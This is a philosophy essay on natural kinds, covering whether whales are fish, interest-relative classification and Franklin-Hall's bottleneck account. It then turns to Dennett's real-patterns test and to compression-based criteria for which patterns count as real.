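John Dupré's *Are Whales Fish?* argues that whales really were fish when people called them fish, and that no scientist has discovered otherwise, because "fish" is not a scientific term. Dictionaries mention cold blood and gills, but some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings, and one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. "Whale" is not a scientific term either. Dolphins are more closely related to the other toothed whales than those whales are to baleen whales, so people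 who distinguish whales from dolphins are sorting mainly by size. Children learn that whales can't be fish because they are mammals, but this follows only if nothing can be both. Dupré suggests teaching them that whales are mammalian fish.

Dupré, who called his general view promiscuous realism, argued that the world contains many real groupings that cut across one another, and that our interests determine which ones we name. Cooks have good reason to group onions together, because certain plants are objectively good for flavouring stews, but biologists have found no reason to do so. Many indigenous peoples likewise classify bats with birds. Chakravartty cites David Ludwig's list of their shared features, which includes wings, light bones, a fast metabolism and a diet of fruit and insects. Someone who knows that an animal belongs to this group can predict a good deal about it.

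Dupré also holds that whales are no longer fish, only because almost all educated speakers now refuse to call them fish. This is plausible as a claim about the English word. Usage can change which animals "fish" refers to without changing what whales and tuna have in common. Dupré is a realist about these similarities, which is consistent with letting speakers choose what to call the animals.

### Selecting kinds or making them

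Chakravartty distinguishes two roles that interests might play. They might lead scientists with different aims to pick out different kinds, all of which exist whether or not anyone thinks they do. Or they might help create kinds that would not otherwise exist. Dupré's view is of the first type. Chakravartty thinks that many recent accounts are of the second type, or waver between the two, because they define kinds by their usefulness for human inference. Boyd's accommodation thesis is an example. Boyd's realism about causal structure does not make him a realist about kinds. Chakravartty concludes that such accounts are compatible with conventionalism but not with traditional realism.

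A realist could insist on the filter and accept a very large number of overlapping kinds. Chakravartty calls this position hyperrealism and argues that it faces a dilemma about where to stop.

- If hyperrealists count only some of the categories that support successful inductions, they need a reason to exclude the rest. They might appeal to scientific authority, to importance or to the number of shared properties, but Chakravartty argues that all these standards reflect human preferences. Hyperrealism then becomes a form of conventionalism.
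- If they count every such category, they have to include money, so they would be claiming that something mind-dependent exists independently of minds.

The second half of the dilemma is less convincing than the first. Hyperrealists could leave money out, since realism by Chakravartty's own definition covers only what exists whether or not anyone thinks it does. We can tell that money fails this test from how money works, without a general theory of naturalness. Hyperrealists could also adopt the definition in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall 2014), which requires only that the facts about which groups are kinds be independent of us, even if the members of those groups are not.

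The first half is harder to answer, because fishermen, ecologists and geneticists all make successful inductions. It is difficult to say why the geneticists' categories should count as more natural than the others without mentioning what geneticists want to know.

Chakravartty still allows that claims about kinds can be objectively true or false. Some philosophers believe that only simple particles exist and that, strictly speaking, there are no tables. They can still agree that one table is taller than another, because the particles make the claim true. Similarly, likenesses, clusters of properties and causal relations can make claims about beryllium true even if the kind beryllium is not a further thing in the world. Chakravartty therefore has little to dispute with a modest realist who never believed in such a thing. They can still disagree about whether the world makes some groupings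 better than others or only supplies the likenesses from which we make them.

### Should philosophers drop the term?

Hacking came to think that philosophers should stop looking for a theory of natural kinds. *Natural Kinds: Rosy Dawn, Scholastic Twilight* (Hacking 2007) accepts that some classifications are more natural than others but denies that there is any useful class, even a vague one, that contains all and only the natural kinds. The standard examples include tigers, lemons, gold, multiple sclerosis, heat and the colour yellow, though it is unclear what heat is supposed to be a kind of. Hacking doubts that a single theory covering all these examples could be useful.

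Contrasting natural kinds with artificial things doesn't help to define them. Kevlar is an artificial material that a company patented, but materials scientists investigate its structure much as they would a mineral's. Hacking thinks induction works best with artefacts, because people make them to behave reliably. Following Goodman, he prefers to speak of kinds that are relevant to some purpose. One of his favourite examples is mud, which matters to farmers, footballers and the mud engineers who work on oil rigs. He also predicts that any discussion that improves our understanding of nature will become clearer if we delete every mention of natural kinds, and he proposes this as a test.

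His main evidence that the concept has failed is the number of incompatible theories about it. Slater, in *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds*, replies that this is weak evidence, because early investigators of electricity also disagreed about what it was, and electricity is real. Slater attributes the disagreement about kinds to conflicting aims. Philosophers have wanted a single theory that covers every scientific category, respects how scientists classify things, and identifies what in the world the categories correspond to. The essentialist T. E. Wilkerson, for example, had a definite account of what kinds are, but had to conclude that species are usually not natural kinds and that some kinds may have only one member. Accounts that cover more of science tend to explain less about why its categories work.

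Slater recommends giving up the first aim. Scientists use many categories that are neither arbitrary nor plausible natural kinds, such as clean runs of an instrument and samples that must stay at −70 degrees. A theory of natural kinds can ignore these and explain only the categories with "rich inductive potential", which support many inferences about their members.

One could instead replace the general concept with several narrower ones, such as stable clusters and lineages. Slater answers with a dilemma from Matthew Barker. If the narrower concepts have something important in common, the general concept is worth keeping. If they don't, it is unclear why each deserves a philosopher's attention.

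Slater's reply shows that there is still something to explain, and it brings the subject back close to Mill's question of why we learn so much more by investigating some classes than others. Hacking could accept most of this and still say that "categories with rich inductive potential" is a clearer name for the topic. Slater himself says that the reasons for keeping the name "natural kinds" are historical.

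### Kinds of people

Classifying people can change them, because they may learn how others classify them and act differently. Hacking called this a looping effect, since the classification then has to change to keep up with the people. His best-known example was multiple personality. Psychiatrists rarely diagnosed it before about 1970. After a few sensational cases, they diagnosed it much more often and the symptoms changed. At first patients had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists came to expect such numbers.

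This makes induction about people harder. According to Jackson's condition, we should not project a property from a sample if its members would have lacked the property had nobody examined them. If some patients would not have developed so many personalities without a psychiatrist who expected them, we can't infer that similar people who never saw a psychiatrist have as many. The date of examination matters here, as it does for grue, but for an ordinary causal reason that we can investigate.

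Hacking once thought that looping separated human kinds sharply from natural kinds. Rachel Cooper argued in 2004 that he had not shown that human kinds cannot be natural kinds. Her conclusion is reasonable, because other kinds also change in response to what we do. When doctors classify a bacterium as dangerous, they treat it with antibiotics, and resistant strains spread. Unlike a patient, the bacterium does not have to know about the classification, but in both cases we can study the classification's causes and effects. A patient's distress, unlike money, may be real whatever anyone calls it, even if the diagnosis helped to cause or shape it. In the 2007 essay, Hacking did not contest Cooper's argument, and wrote that human kinds form even less of a class than natural kinds do.

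### Categorical bottlenecks

Franklin-Hall offers the most developed account of how kinds could depend on interests without depending very closely on ours. Her account starts from a difficulty for realists, who say that natural kinds do not depend on us at all but usually consult the sciences to find out what the kinds are. What scientists want to explain influences how they classify things. Hendry has suggested, for example, that if early chemists had cared more about reaction speeds, they might have defined the elements partly by atomic weight. If scientists with other interests would have had other categories, Franklin-Hall argues, it would be remarkable luck if our categories matched the real kinds.

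Realists may reply that scientists with the wrong interests would have been less successful. But one scientist might want to know every detail of every individual, and another might care only about the coarsest patterns. Both would use categories that seem odd to us, and both could succeed by their own standards.

This argument works best against realists who think there are few kinds. On Dupré's view, scientists with different interests would usually have found different real groupings, so it takes no great luck to find some. Dupré still has to explain what is special about the groupings that count as real.

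Franklin-Hall gives up full realism and builds an alternative in three stages.

1. Suppose that natural kinds are the categories that best serve our aims, whatever those are. If all we wanted was to pick out a certain group of three ceiling fans and a geranium, that group would be a natural kind, which is absurd.
2. Suppose instead that only epistemic aims count, such as prediction and explanation. This works better, because inquirers with different aims will often need the same categories. If properties cluster, people interested in different properties of tigers will still draw the same boundary around tigers. Some things are also useful in many explanations. Animals from snails to seals have neurons, which contribute to so many abilities that people who study quite different behaviour will all need the category. But some properties do not follow the usual clusters. Patterns of tooth wear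 depend on diet and surroundings, so an animal may share them with a neighbour of another species rather than with its own. If biologists had studied only such properties, this second account would give them different natural kinds.
3. A natural kind therefore has to serve other inquirers too. It corresponds to a category that serves actual inquirers well and also serves most "neighbouring agents", who differ somewhat from us in their epistemic aims and mental capacities.

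Franklin-Hall calls these categories bottlenecks, because many different purposes lead to the same category, as liquid from all parts of a bottle flows to its neck. A bottleneck category does not have to be the best possible one for every agent. Franklin-Hall imagines a space of inquirers in which similar ones are close together, and our neighbours are those within a certain distance of us. Someone who shares all our aims except an interest in wombats is close to us, while someone who wants only to compare how fast animals move is further away.

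The account excludes groupings we find convenient only because we are used to them. Navigators could have divided the stars into different constellations that worked just as well. Some of our neighbours would have learnt those and would find ours less convenient, so our constellations are not natural kinds. The account also favours categories likely to last, since many of the neighbours are future scientists whose priorities will differ from ours.

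But the results depend on which inquirers count. Suppose the range contains fifteen possible inquirers who study chemical reactions and five who study radioactive decay. Sorting atoms by number of protons serves fifteen of the twenty well, so the elements pass. If we add twenty more who study only decay, sorting by protons serves fifteen of the forty, and sorting by isotope serves twenty-five. The elements now fail, although nothing about atoms has changed.

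Franklin-Hall accepts that we set the limit, and that we also decide which inquirers are close together. She regards this as an advantage, because if our own commitments determine what counts as a natural kind, we can explain how we find out which kinds are natural. But we also need a way to count possible inquirers before we can say what serves most of them. Four objects form 16 classes, and we can imagine 16 inquirers, each of whom wants only to predict which objects belong to a different one of those classes. Each class then directly serves one inquirer, and none is a bottleneck. This is the same problem as Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, with inquirers in place of properties. Franklin-Hall can avoid it by giving the strange inquirers little or no weight, but that requires a prior distinction between good and bad features. She is officially neutral about whether such a distinction exists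 in the world, and assumes for the sake of argument that it does.

She adds that one reason to prefer categories that serve many inquirers is that we want to leave future scientists something useful. She concedes that someone who would rather steer those scientists towards particular questions might reasonably adopt a different theory of natural kinds. On her account, then, natural kinds are largely independent of what we are investigating but depend on what we think science is for.

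Comparing categories by how many inquirers they serve is less arbitrary than setting a cut-off. The category of beryllium serves more inquirers than the category of things within three metres of a certain desk, for almost any range of inquirers that someone might seriously propose. The question of which minds count also arises for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### Are dolphins fish?

Bloggers have had a similar dispute about dolphins. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, described things as points in a space of properties, much as Gärdenfors does, and held that a good word picks out a cluster of points. He thought it was a mistake to list dolphins as fish alongside salmon, guppies, sharks and trout, and rejected the excuse that people can define words however they like.

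In 2014 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended people who call whales fish. He imagined King Solomon with one ministry for water animals and another for land animals. Whales belong with the first because catching them takes ships, and a ministry of mammals would be no use to Solomon. Alexander compared categories to national borders, which may be more or less convenient but cannot be true or false.

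Zack Davis replied to this sort of defence in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). Davis concedes that ancient sailors had good reason to use a word that covered both dolphins and salmon. If they heard that an unfamiliar animal belonged to this group, they could correctly expect fins and a streamlined body. But they would be wrong to expect a dolphin to lay eggs, as 97% of known fish species do. Davis argues that our interests determine which features we want to predict, and the facts then determine which boundaries predict them well.

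A small example shows how this works. Suppose we want to divide five animals into two groups.

| | Lives in water | Fins | Streamlined | Warm-blooded | Gives milk | Has lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Trout | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Dolphin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Horse | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Monkey | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

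We score a division by guessing that each animal has the features that most of its group has, then counting the mistakes. A sailor cares about the first three features, and grouping the dolphin with the salmon and trout leads to no mistakes about these, while grouping it with the horse and monkey leads to three. A vet cares about the last three features, for which the scores are reversed. Each person has a single best division, and preferring a different one would not reduce the number of mistakes it leads to.

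If we count all six features equally, the two divisions tie with three mistakes each. Adding "has a four-chambered heart" would favour the vet's division, and adding "has a dorsal fin" would restore the tie. If we leave out dorsal fins because they are just more fins, we have a similar reason to leave out four-chambered hearts, which tend to go with warm blood. The facts therefore determine the best division only after we have decided which features to include, how much weight to give each and how many groups we want. With three groups, the dolphin could have its own and there would be no mistakes. Dupré's "mammalian fish" also avoids mistakes by placing the dolphin in two overlapping groups. "Fish" predicts the first three features and "mammal" the last three.

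Davis and Alexander agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Solomon's officials care about how to catch animals, so their categories are good by Davis's standard. Davis objects to choosing a boundary because of interests unrelated to prediction. A political map can leave out all mountains because its users don't need them, but leaving Mount Everest off a map of mountains because the mapmaker's sister died there is the kind of choice he objects to.

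Davis argues that someone who calls dolphins fish but still predicts that dolphins give milk must be keeping track of dolphins separately, and so is still using the distinction even without a word for it. Other people, who have only the word "fish" to go on, will predict less well.

Davis shows this with job titles. Suppose that two thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and one third have high pay and a grand title. Anyone who knows a job's title can then work out whether its pay is low or high, and the mutual information between title and pay is about 0.92 bits. If employers give grand titles to half of the badly paid workers without raising their pay, the mutual information falls to about 0.25 bits. The new titles may please the workers, but everyone else can learn much less about the jobs from them.

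In a later essay, *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, Davis considers the objection that sorting animals by ancestry instead of visible features is itself arbitrary. One possible answer is that ancestry is a good basis for sorting when we don't yet know which features will matter. Dolphins resemble fish mainly in features that help them swim, because similar conditions favoured similar shapes. They resemble other mammals in a great many features unrelated to swimming, from the bones of the ear to the chemistry of milk, because they inherited them from common ancestors. Someone who already knew that only swimming mattered would have no reason to sort by ancestry, but Franklin-Hall's future scientists don't know in advance which features will matter.

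Ancestry alone does not justify Yudkowsky's list, however. In 2021 Nate Soares, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if "fish" has to be a complete branch of the family tree, then mammals are fish too. (Davis responded in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*.) Lungfish, for example, are more closely related to horses than to trout. To exclude dolphins but include lungfish, we have to combine ancestry with facts about how animals look and live.

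Davis's standard also assumes we have a reasonable list of features to choose from. Davis admits that the space of all properties is not well defined, because it isn't clear how anyone could list them all, and proposes using whichever properties interest us. This works for the sailor and the vet, who both start with ordinary features such as fins and milk, but it does not exclude features like grue.

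## Dennett's test for real patterns

Davis scores a way of grouping animals by how well it predicts a chosen list of features. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more general test in *Real Patterns* (1991): a pattern exists in data if it lets us describe the data more briefly than a point-by-point list would. Dennett wanted to know whether beliefs are real, but other philosophers have since applied the test to fluids, species and much else that does not appear in fundamental physics.

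### Beliefs and centres of gravity

If you throw a brick at someone who sees it coming, you can predict that they will duck, because they believe it will hit them and don't want it to. To make the same prediction from physics, you would have to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals through the nerves, which nobody can do in practice. Dennett calls the first method the intentional stance. We treat something as an agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to act rationally on them. The method works well on people and many animals, but beliefs might still be only a convenient fiction.

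Most philosophers thought that beliefs must either exist or not. Jerry Fodor held that they exist as structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". Paul Churchland expected neuroscientists to find a better way to predict behaviour, after which we would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett wanted a position in between and compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points that physicists find very useful. The comparison settled little, since Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful simplifications, and Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real.

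Dennett replied that some abstract objects are better than others. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is as well defined as the Moon's centre of gravity, but scientists have no use for it. The contrast resembles the one between beryllium and the things within three metres of a certain desk. Dennett used patterns simple enough to print on a page to explain the difference.

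### The test on 900 dots

Dennett wrote a program that printed six pictures, called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, making five black squares separated by white gaps, a pattern Dennett named "bar code". The program then added random noise to the pattern. Bedau and Humphreys's anthology *Emergence* (2008) gives the proportions of noise for frames A to F.

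Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Alternatively, the sender can describe the pattern and then say which dots break it, so that the receiver can draw perfect bars and correct the errors. This takes the number of bits needed to describe the pattern plus the number needed to specify the errors. Suppose that 10% noise means each dot has a 10% chance of being the wrong colour. The errors are then like tosses of a biased coin, and specifying them takes, on average, 900 times the entropy of one toss. That entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the errors take about 422 bits.

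| Frame | Noise | Cost of the errors | Saved, before paying for the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 bits | 827 bits |
| B | 10% | 422 bits | 478 bits |
| A and C | 25% | 730 bits | 170 bits |
| E | 33% | 823 bits | 77 bits |
| F | 50% | 900 bits | 0 bits |

In frame F, knowing where the bars should be does not help you predict the colour of any dot. A description that mentions the bars is slightly longer than the list, so bar code is not a pattern in frame F, even though the same program printed the frame.

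These figures assume an efficient code. Dennett suggests listing the exceptions, as in "dots 57, 88, . . .", and each number up to 900 takes about 10 bits. Frame D has about nine exceptions, so listing them takes about 90 bits, not much more than 73. But frame B has about ninety, and listing those would take about 900 bits, which is no shorter than the bitmap. A code that records the gaps between exceptions would be much shorter, because most of the gaps are short. Dennett's test allows for this, since it requires only that a shorter description exist, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

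Dennett requires a system that can describe any frame, which rules out the shortcut of calling the frames A to F and sending a single letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so a system that gave each its own name would need names about 900 bits long.

A pattern can pass the test without being easy to see. If we translated frame B into a code with one symbol for every four dots, the groups of four would not line up with the bars of ten, and hardly anyone would notice a pattern, but the frame could still be compressed by the same amount. Dennett concludes that creatures with other senses or interests might find patterns that we miss, and that these "would be there all along".

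Often we don't need an exact copy. For some purposes "bar code with 25% noise" is enough, and under that description frames A and C show the same pattern, although their errors fall in different places. According to *Computational Mechanics*, Dennett was the first to give an account of patterns in which error-tolerant prediction is central.

### What a glider saves

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and time advances in ticks. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. If exactly three of them are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off.

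Five cells in a certain arrangement make a glider:

```
Tick 0    Tick 1    Tick 2    Tick 3    Tick 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

The top cell at tick 0 has only one neighbour that is on, so it goes off. The cell below the middle of the row of three has three neighbours that are on, so it comes on. After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. After eight ticks it includes none of the cells it started with. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, says that gliders "persist only structurally". Nothing moves at the level of cells, since each cell stays in place and switches on or off.

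Suppose we want to know where a glider will be after 400 ticks on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Working cell by cell always gives the right answer, but we have to apply the rule 400 million times. If we know that a glider moves one cell down and one cell right every four ticks, we can predict that it will be 100 cells lower and 100 cells further right. This prediction fails whenever something gets in the way, such as an "eater", a shape that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. If this happens to one glider in twenty, our prediction will be right 95% of the time with almost no calculation.

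Thinking in terms of gliders saves work in predicting later grids more than it saves bits in describing them. The rule and the starting grid determine every later grid, so they describe the whole history in about a million bits instead of 400 million, without mentioning gliders. Dennett seems to count both kinds of saving in a pattern's favour, but a description that saves bits may not save work, because a very short one may take a very long time to unpack.

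With enough gliders and eaters, one could build a working computer on the grid. The science writer William Poundstone calculated that a version able to copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow. If such a computer were playing chess, someone who realised this could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Treating the whole as a chess player works even though no individual cell is a belief or an intention. Dennett thinks the intentional stance saves us about as much work when we apply it to people.

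Fodor could answer that the pattern shows through the noise because something orderly produces it, just as a program that prints perfect bars underlies the frames. Dennett therefore made more frames by a different process. He scattered black dots more densely around five positions, then repeatedly picked a column of three dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step of the process had drawn one. The example shows that orderly behaviour need not come from equally orderly sentences in the brain, though it doesn't rule them out, and Dennett did not claim that it did.

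### Jones and Brown

Dennett imagines two people betting on what comes next in a series of dots. Jones predicts the dots using a simple bar code pattern and accepts a high error rate. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own must be real too, since he is getting rich by betting on it.

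Jones may even make more money than Brown. If every bet wins or loses a dollar, Jones gains 34 cents a bet on average and Brown gains 90 cents. But if each of Brown's predictions takes three times as long to work out as each of Jones's, Jones makes $1.02 in the time Brown makes 90 cents.

Dennett says there may be no ground for calling one of them right and the other wrong. Here that is true mainly because they disagree about little, since Brown's pattern contains Jones's and adds to it. If we care only about bits, we can rank the two. Jones needs 823 bits a frame for errors and Brown needs about 258, so Brown has the shorter description unless his pattern takes over 565 bits more to state. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* (Gładziejewski 2025) describes a standard rule of this kind, which chooses the model with the smallest total for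 the model and its errors. Jones can reject the rule only if he cares about something else, such as speed.

In the second, harder case, Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella and attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Suppose each makes 100 yes-or-no predictions about what she will do. They agree on 80, of which 76 turn out right. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right ten times, so each has 86 successes. If nothing in the record indicates which of them will be right the next time they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve. They also disagree about which parts of Ella's behaviour are pattern and which are noise. Dennett holds that both patterns could be equally real and that "nothing deeper would settle the issue".

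Donald Davidson, whose view of belief was similar to Dennett's, compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which report the same facts in different units. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because the two scales never give conflicting predictions, whereas two interpreters, Jones and Brown, might disagree about whether Ella will take her own life.

Something settles what Ella will do, and a detailed enough study of her brain might reveal it in advance. Dennett accepts this, but says that anyone who studies her brain that closely has given up the intentional stance for a more laborious method. Jones and Brown both expected to be wrong sometimes, so one wrong prediction refutes neither of them, however important the occasion.

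This is persuasive if their records stay equally good. Dennett admits that one interpretation will often fit new cases better, and claims only that this need not always happen. His claim also depends on Fodor being wrong that beliefs are sentences in the brain. If Ella's beliefs were such sentences, a scientist who could read them would know which interpretation was correct.

### Is this realism?

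At the end of the paper Dennett asks whether his view is a sort of realism or instrumentalism, which treats beliefs merely as tools for prediction. He declines to answer, because he thinks "the view itself is clearer than either of the labels". Three years later, in *Get Real* (1994), he wrote that he no longer called it instrumentalism. He also described the patterns that biologists pick out with words like "herbivore" as "perfectly real", even if an enormous list of physical conditions would predict just as much. The question was still open when a book of essays on the paper came out in 2026. Dennett had planned to reply to each chapter but died before he could, as one of the editors told the University of Arizona in *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

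Gładziejewski divides the view into two parts, which seems the best way to understand it. The first is that whether a description is accurate and shorter than the list is a mathematical fact. The second is that our choice among good descriptions depends on how much detail we need and how much calculation we can do. The first part is realist, but it does not require patterns to be fundamental, as *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) emphasises. Trees did badly on Lewis's measure because their definition in terms of physics is so long, but they can do well on Dennett's test, which depends on how much we save by talking about them.

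Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, applies the idea to a sealed box of fluid. A full description would give the position and velocity of each of its roughly 10²⁴ atoms, which takes six numbers per atom. Physicists can instead describe how density, pressure and temperature vary across the box. Wallace counts the fluid as a real pattern in the atoms' behaviour because theories that mention it explain and predict so much. But he worries about what "real" adds, since a physicist who uses fluid dynamics does the same science whether or not she calls fluids real. If "real" only means "useful to talk about", then the view is instrumentalism after all, about solid matter as well as beliefs.

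Usefulness also varies with the user. *The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) gives the example of a large checkerboard that shows up through noise in a grid of small squares. Whether the checkerboard counts as real would depend on how much error we are willing to accept, and a theory that allowed no error would leave it out. This is an objection to Wallace's version, but a much weaker one to the test on the dots. In that test, the description lists every exception, so it reproduces the frame with no error, and describing frame D as bar code still saves hundreds of bits.

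*Laws of Nature and the Reality of the Wave Function* (2015) makes a related objection, that Dennett's view makes reality relative to a choice of language. This is correct for a single frame. Instead of calling dots black or white, people could call a dot a "match" if it has the same colour as the corresponding dot in one particular random frame, and a "mismatch" if it doesn't. They could then describe the random frame as "all match", which takes a few bits, so they would find a pattern in it. Frame D would be a jumble of matches and mismatches that they couldn't describe in much less than 900 bits, so they would find only noise there.

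The disagreement shrinks with more data, as the invariance theorem implies. Suppose these people compare ten frames like D with the same random frame. They can use 900 bits to describe the random frame in terms of black and white, and then use our description of the bars. Listing the errors in all ten frames takes about 730 bits, so the total is about 1,630 bits plus the length of the pattern. A complete list takes 9,000 bits, so bar code is a real pattern by their own standard.

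Data from before t cannot rule out a grue-like pattern such as "bar code until t, and the reverse afterwards". In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) finds a second criterion in Dennett's talk of betting, which is that a real pattern must also predict new data better than chance. Either the grue-like pattern or plain bar code will fail that test, but only after t.

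## Which compressible patterns count as real

Data that pass Dennett's test usually contain many patterns. McAllister's example is sea level. The sea surface bulges by about 20 kilometres at the equator because the Earth rotates. The surface is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. It is about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, because of currents, tides, winds and other factors. These three patterns overlap in the same measurements, and oceanographers don't have to choose between them.

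But compression also admits patterns that nobody would want to count as real. A description that mentions the equatorial bulge only for every third measurement still saves bits, and so does a code in which the letter Z stands for all of this year's data. Several philosophers have therefore proposed further conditions. A good condition would exclude such gerrymandered patterns without assuming that our way of describing the data is the right one.

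### Projection and redundancy

James Ladyman and Don Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), applied Dennett's idea to everything that scientists describe. Ladyman summarizes the view as "to be is to be a real pattern", an alternative to Quine's slogan that to be is to be the value of a variable. Ladyman and Ross added two conditions to Dennett's requirement of compression.

A real pattern has to be projectible, which for them means we can use it to calculate many things we haven't observed. An equation of motion, for example, gives a planet's later positions from its present one, for any number of starting points. The code with the letter Z fails because it doesn't help with next year's data. Suñé and Martínez (2021), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, point out a loophole. If a table that pairs one input with one output is too trivial to count, someone could combine many inputs into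 one long input and many outputs into one long output, and the same kind of table would cover them all. They close the loophole by requiring that a very simple universal computer produce the output when it runs the pattern as its program, so any table adds to the pattern's length.

A real pattern must also not be redundant. Ladyman and Ross wanted to accept all the patterns required to reconstruct the data without loss, and no others. They measured complexity by logical depth, the number of steps it takes to produce a string from its shortest program, but Suñé and Martínez restate the condition with Kolmogorov complexity. They use the conditional complexity K(D|P), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it has P as an input. P carries information about D if K(D|P) is smaller than K(D). On their restatement, P is real if there is some dataset D such that

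- P carries information about D, and
- no pattern less complex than P is enough to reconstruct the whole of D.

### A test with conditional complexity

Suñé and Martínez show that this lets in redundant patterns. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be random strings of 200 megabytes each, let A be all three joined together, and let D be two copies of A. D is 1,200 megabytes long, but its complexity is only about 600, since a program can store A and print it twice. Now let Q be A₁ followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise. Q carries information about D, because someone who has Q needs only another 400 megabytes, for A₂ and A₃, to reconstruct D. Reconstructing D from scratch takes about 600 megabytes, so nothing less complex than Q is enough. Q therefore counts as real, even though half of it is noise.

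We can't fix this by always preferring the shorter of two informative patterns. The first half of A₂ is shorter than A₁, but it is no substitute, because it describes a different part of D. We need to know whether Q adds anything to what P already tells us, and we can find out by giving a program both. Suñé and Martínez call Q dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

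The equation means that adding Q does not shorten the description of D. The inequality determines which pattern to drop when each makes the other unnecessary. A pattern is real if, for at least one dataset, it carries information and is not dispensable. Q is dispensable in D because anyone who has A₁ needs another 400 megabytes with or without Q, and A₁ is less complex than Q. A₁ does not make A₂ dispensable, because adding A₂ reduces the amount still needed from 400 megabytes to 200.

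The last two rows of the table are additions to their example.

| Pattern | Complexity | Still needed for D | Ladyman and Ross, restated | Suñé and Martínez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 MB | almost nothing | real | real |
| A₁ | 200 MB | 400 MB | real | real |
| Q, which is A₁ plus noise | 400 MB | 400 MB | real | not real in D |
| Every third digit of A | 200 MB | 400 MB | real | real |
| Where A₁ and A₂ have the same digit | 200 MB | 400 MB | real | real |

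The new criterion removes the noisy pattern but keeps the gerrymandered ones. The string made up of every third digit of A is random and saves 200 megabytes, and no simpler pattern contains all its information about D. The same is true of a list of the places where A₁ and A₂ agree. That list resembles "matched", the feature that made a white swan more like a duckling than like a black swan. We can work out A₂ from A₁ and the list, just as we can work out the list from A₁ and A₂, and conditional complexity does not favour either starting point.

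McAllister objects to the original condition for the opposite reason, that it allows only one real pattern in each dataset. The objection is roughly right for patterns that reproduce the whole dataset, since the least complex one excludes the rest. But A₁ and A₂ both satisfy the condition, because each reproduces only part of the dataset.

Suñé and Martínez argue that partial patterns should count as real. The usual method in information theory finds the best model of an entire dataset and treats whatever the model leaves out as noise. But biologists study patterns such as CpG islands, stretches of DNA where the base G follows the base C unusually often. These patterns are important even though nobody could reconstruct a genome from them alone.

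They also admit that anyone can make a random string count as real by writing it out twice and calling the result a dataset. The criterion is therefore only interesting for genuine data from actual research, and they leave open what makes data genuine. The choice of universal machine matters too. They cite Steve Petersen's conclusion that the bias this introduces is negligible if the machine is small enough. But measuring a machine's size requires a language, so this only helps someone who already has a suitable language.

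### Counting the interpretation

A row of a thousand randomly set switches can be read as any message of a thousand binary digits if we choose separately for each switch whether "up" means 1 or 0. The message comes from the key that records these choices, which takes about a thousand bits to write down. Tyler Millhouse proposes counting the length of such keys when deciding whether a pattern is real.

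Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, asks when a physical system really carries out a computation. An interpretation consists of two functions. One maps the system's physical states to states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to physical interventions. For a pocket calculator, the first might treat a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0, and the second might treat pressing a certain key as entering a 7. The interpretation must also preserve counterfactuals. If someone had entered 3 + 5 instead of 2 + 5, the calculator would have shown 8. A brick fails because it would have gone through the same states whatever sum we had in mind. Among the interpretations that pass, Millhouse prefers the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

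In "Really Real Patterns" (2021), Millhouse extended the idea to patterns in general, arguing that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is. The Santa Fe Institute illustrates the paper with a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. The researchers wanted to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into scans. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and some of them will match almost any task by chance, so much of the apparent pattern comes from the choice of region.

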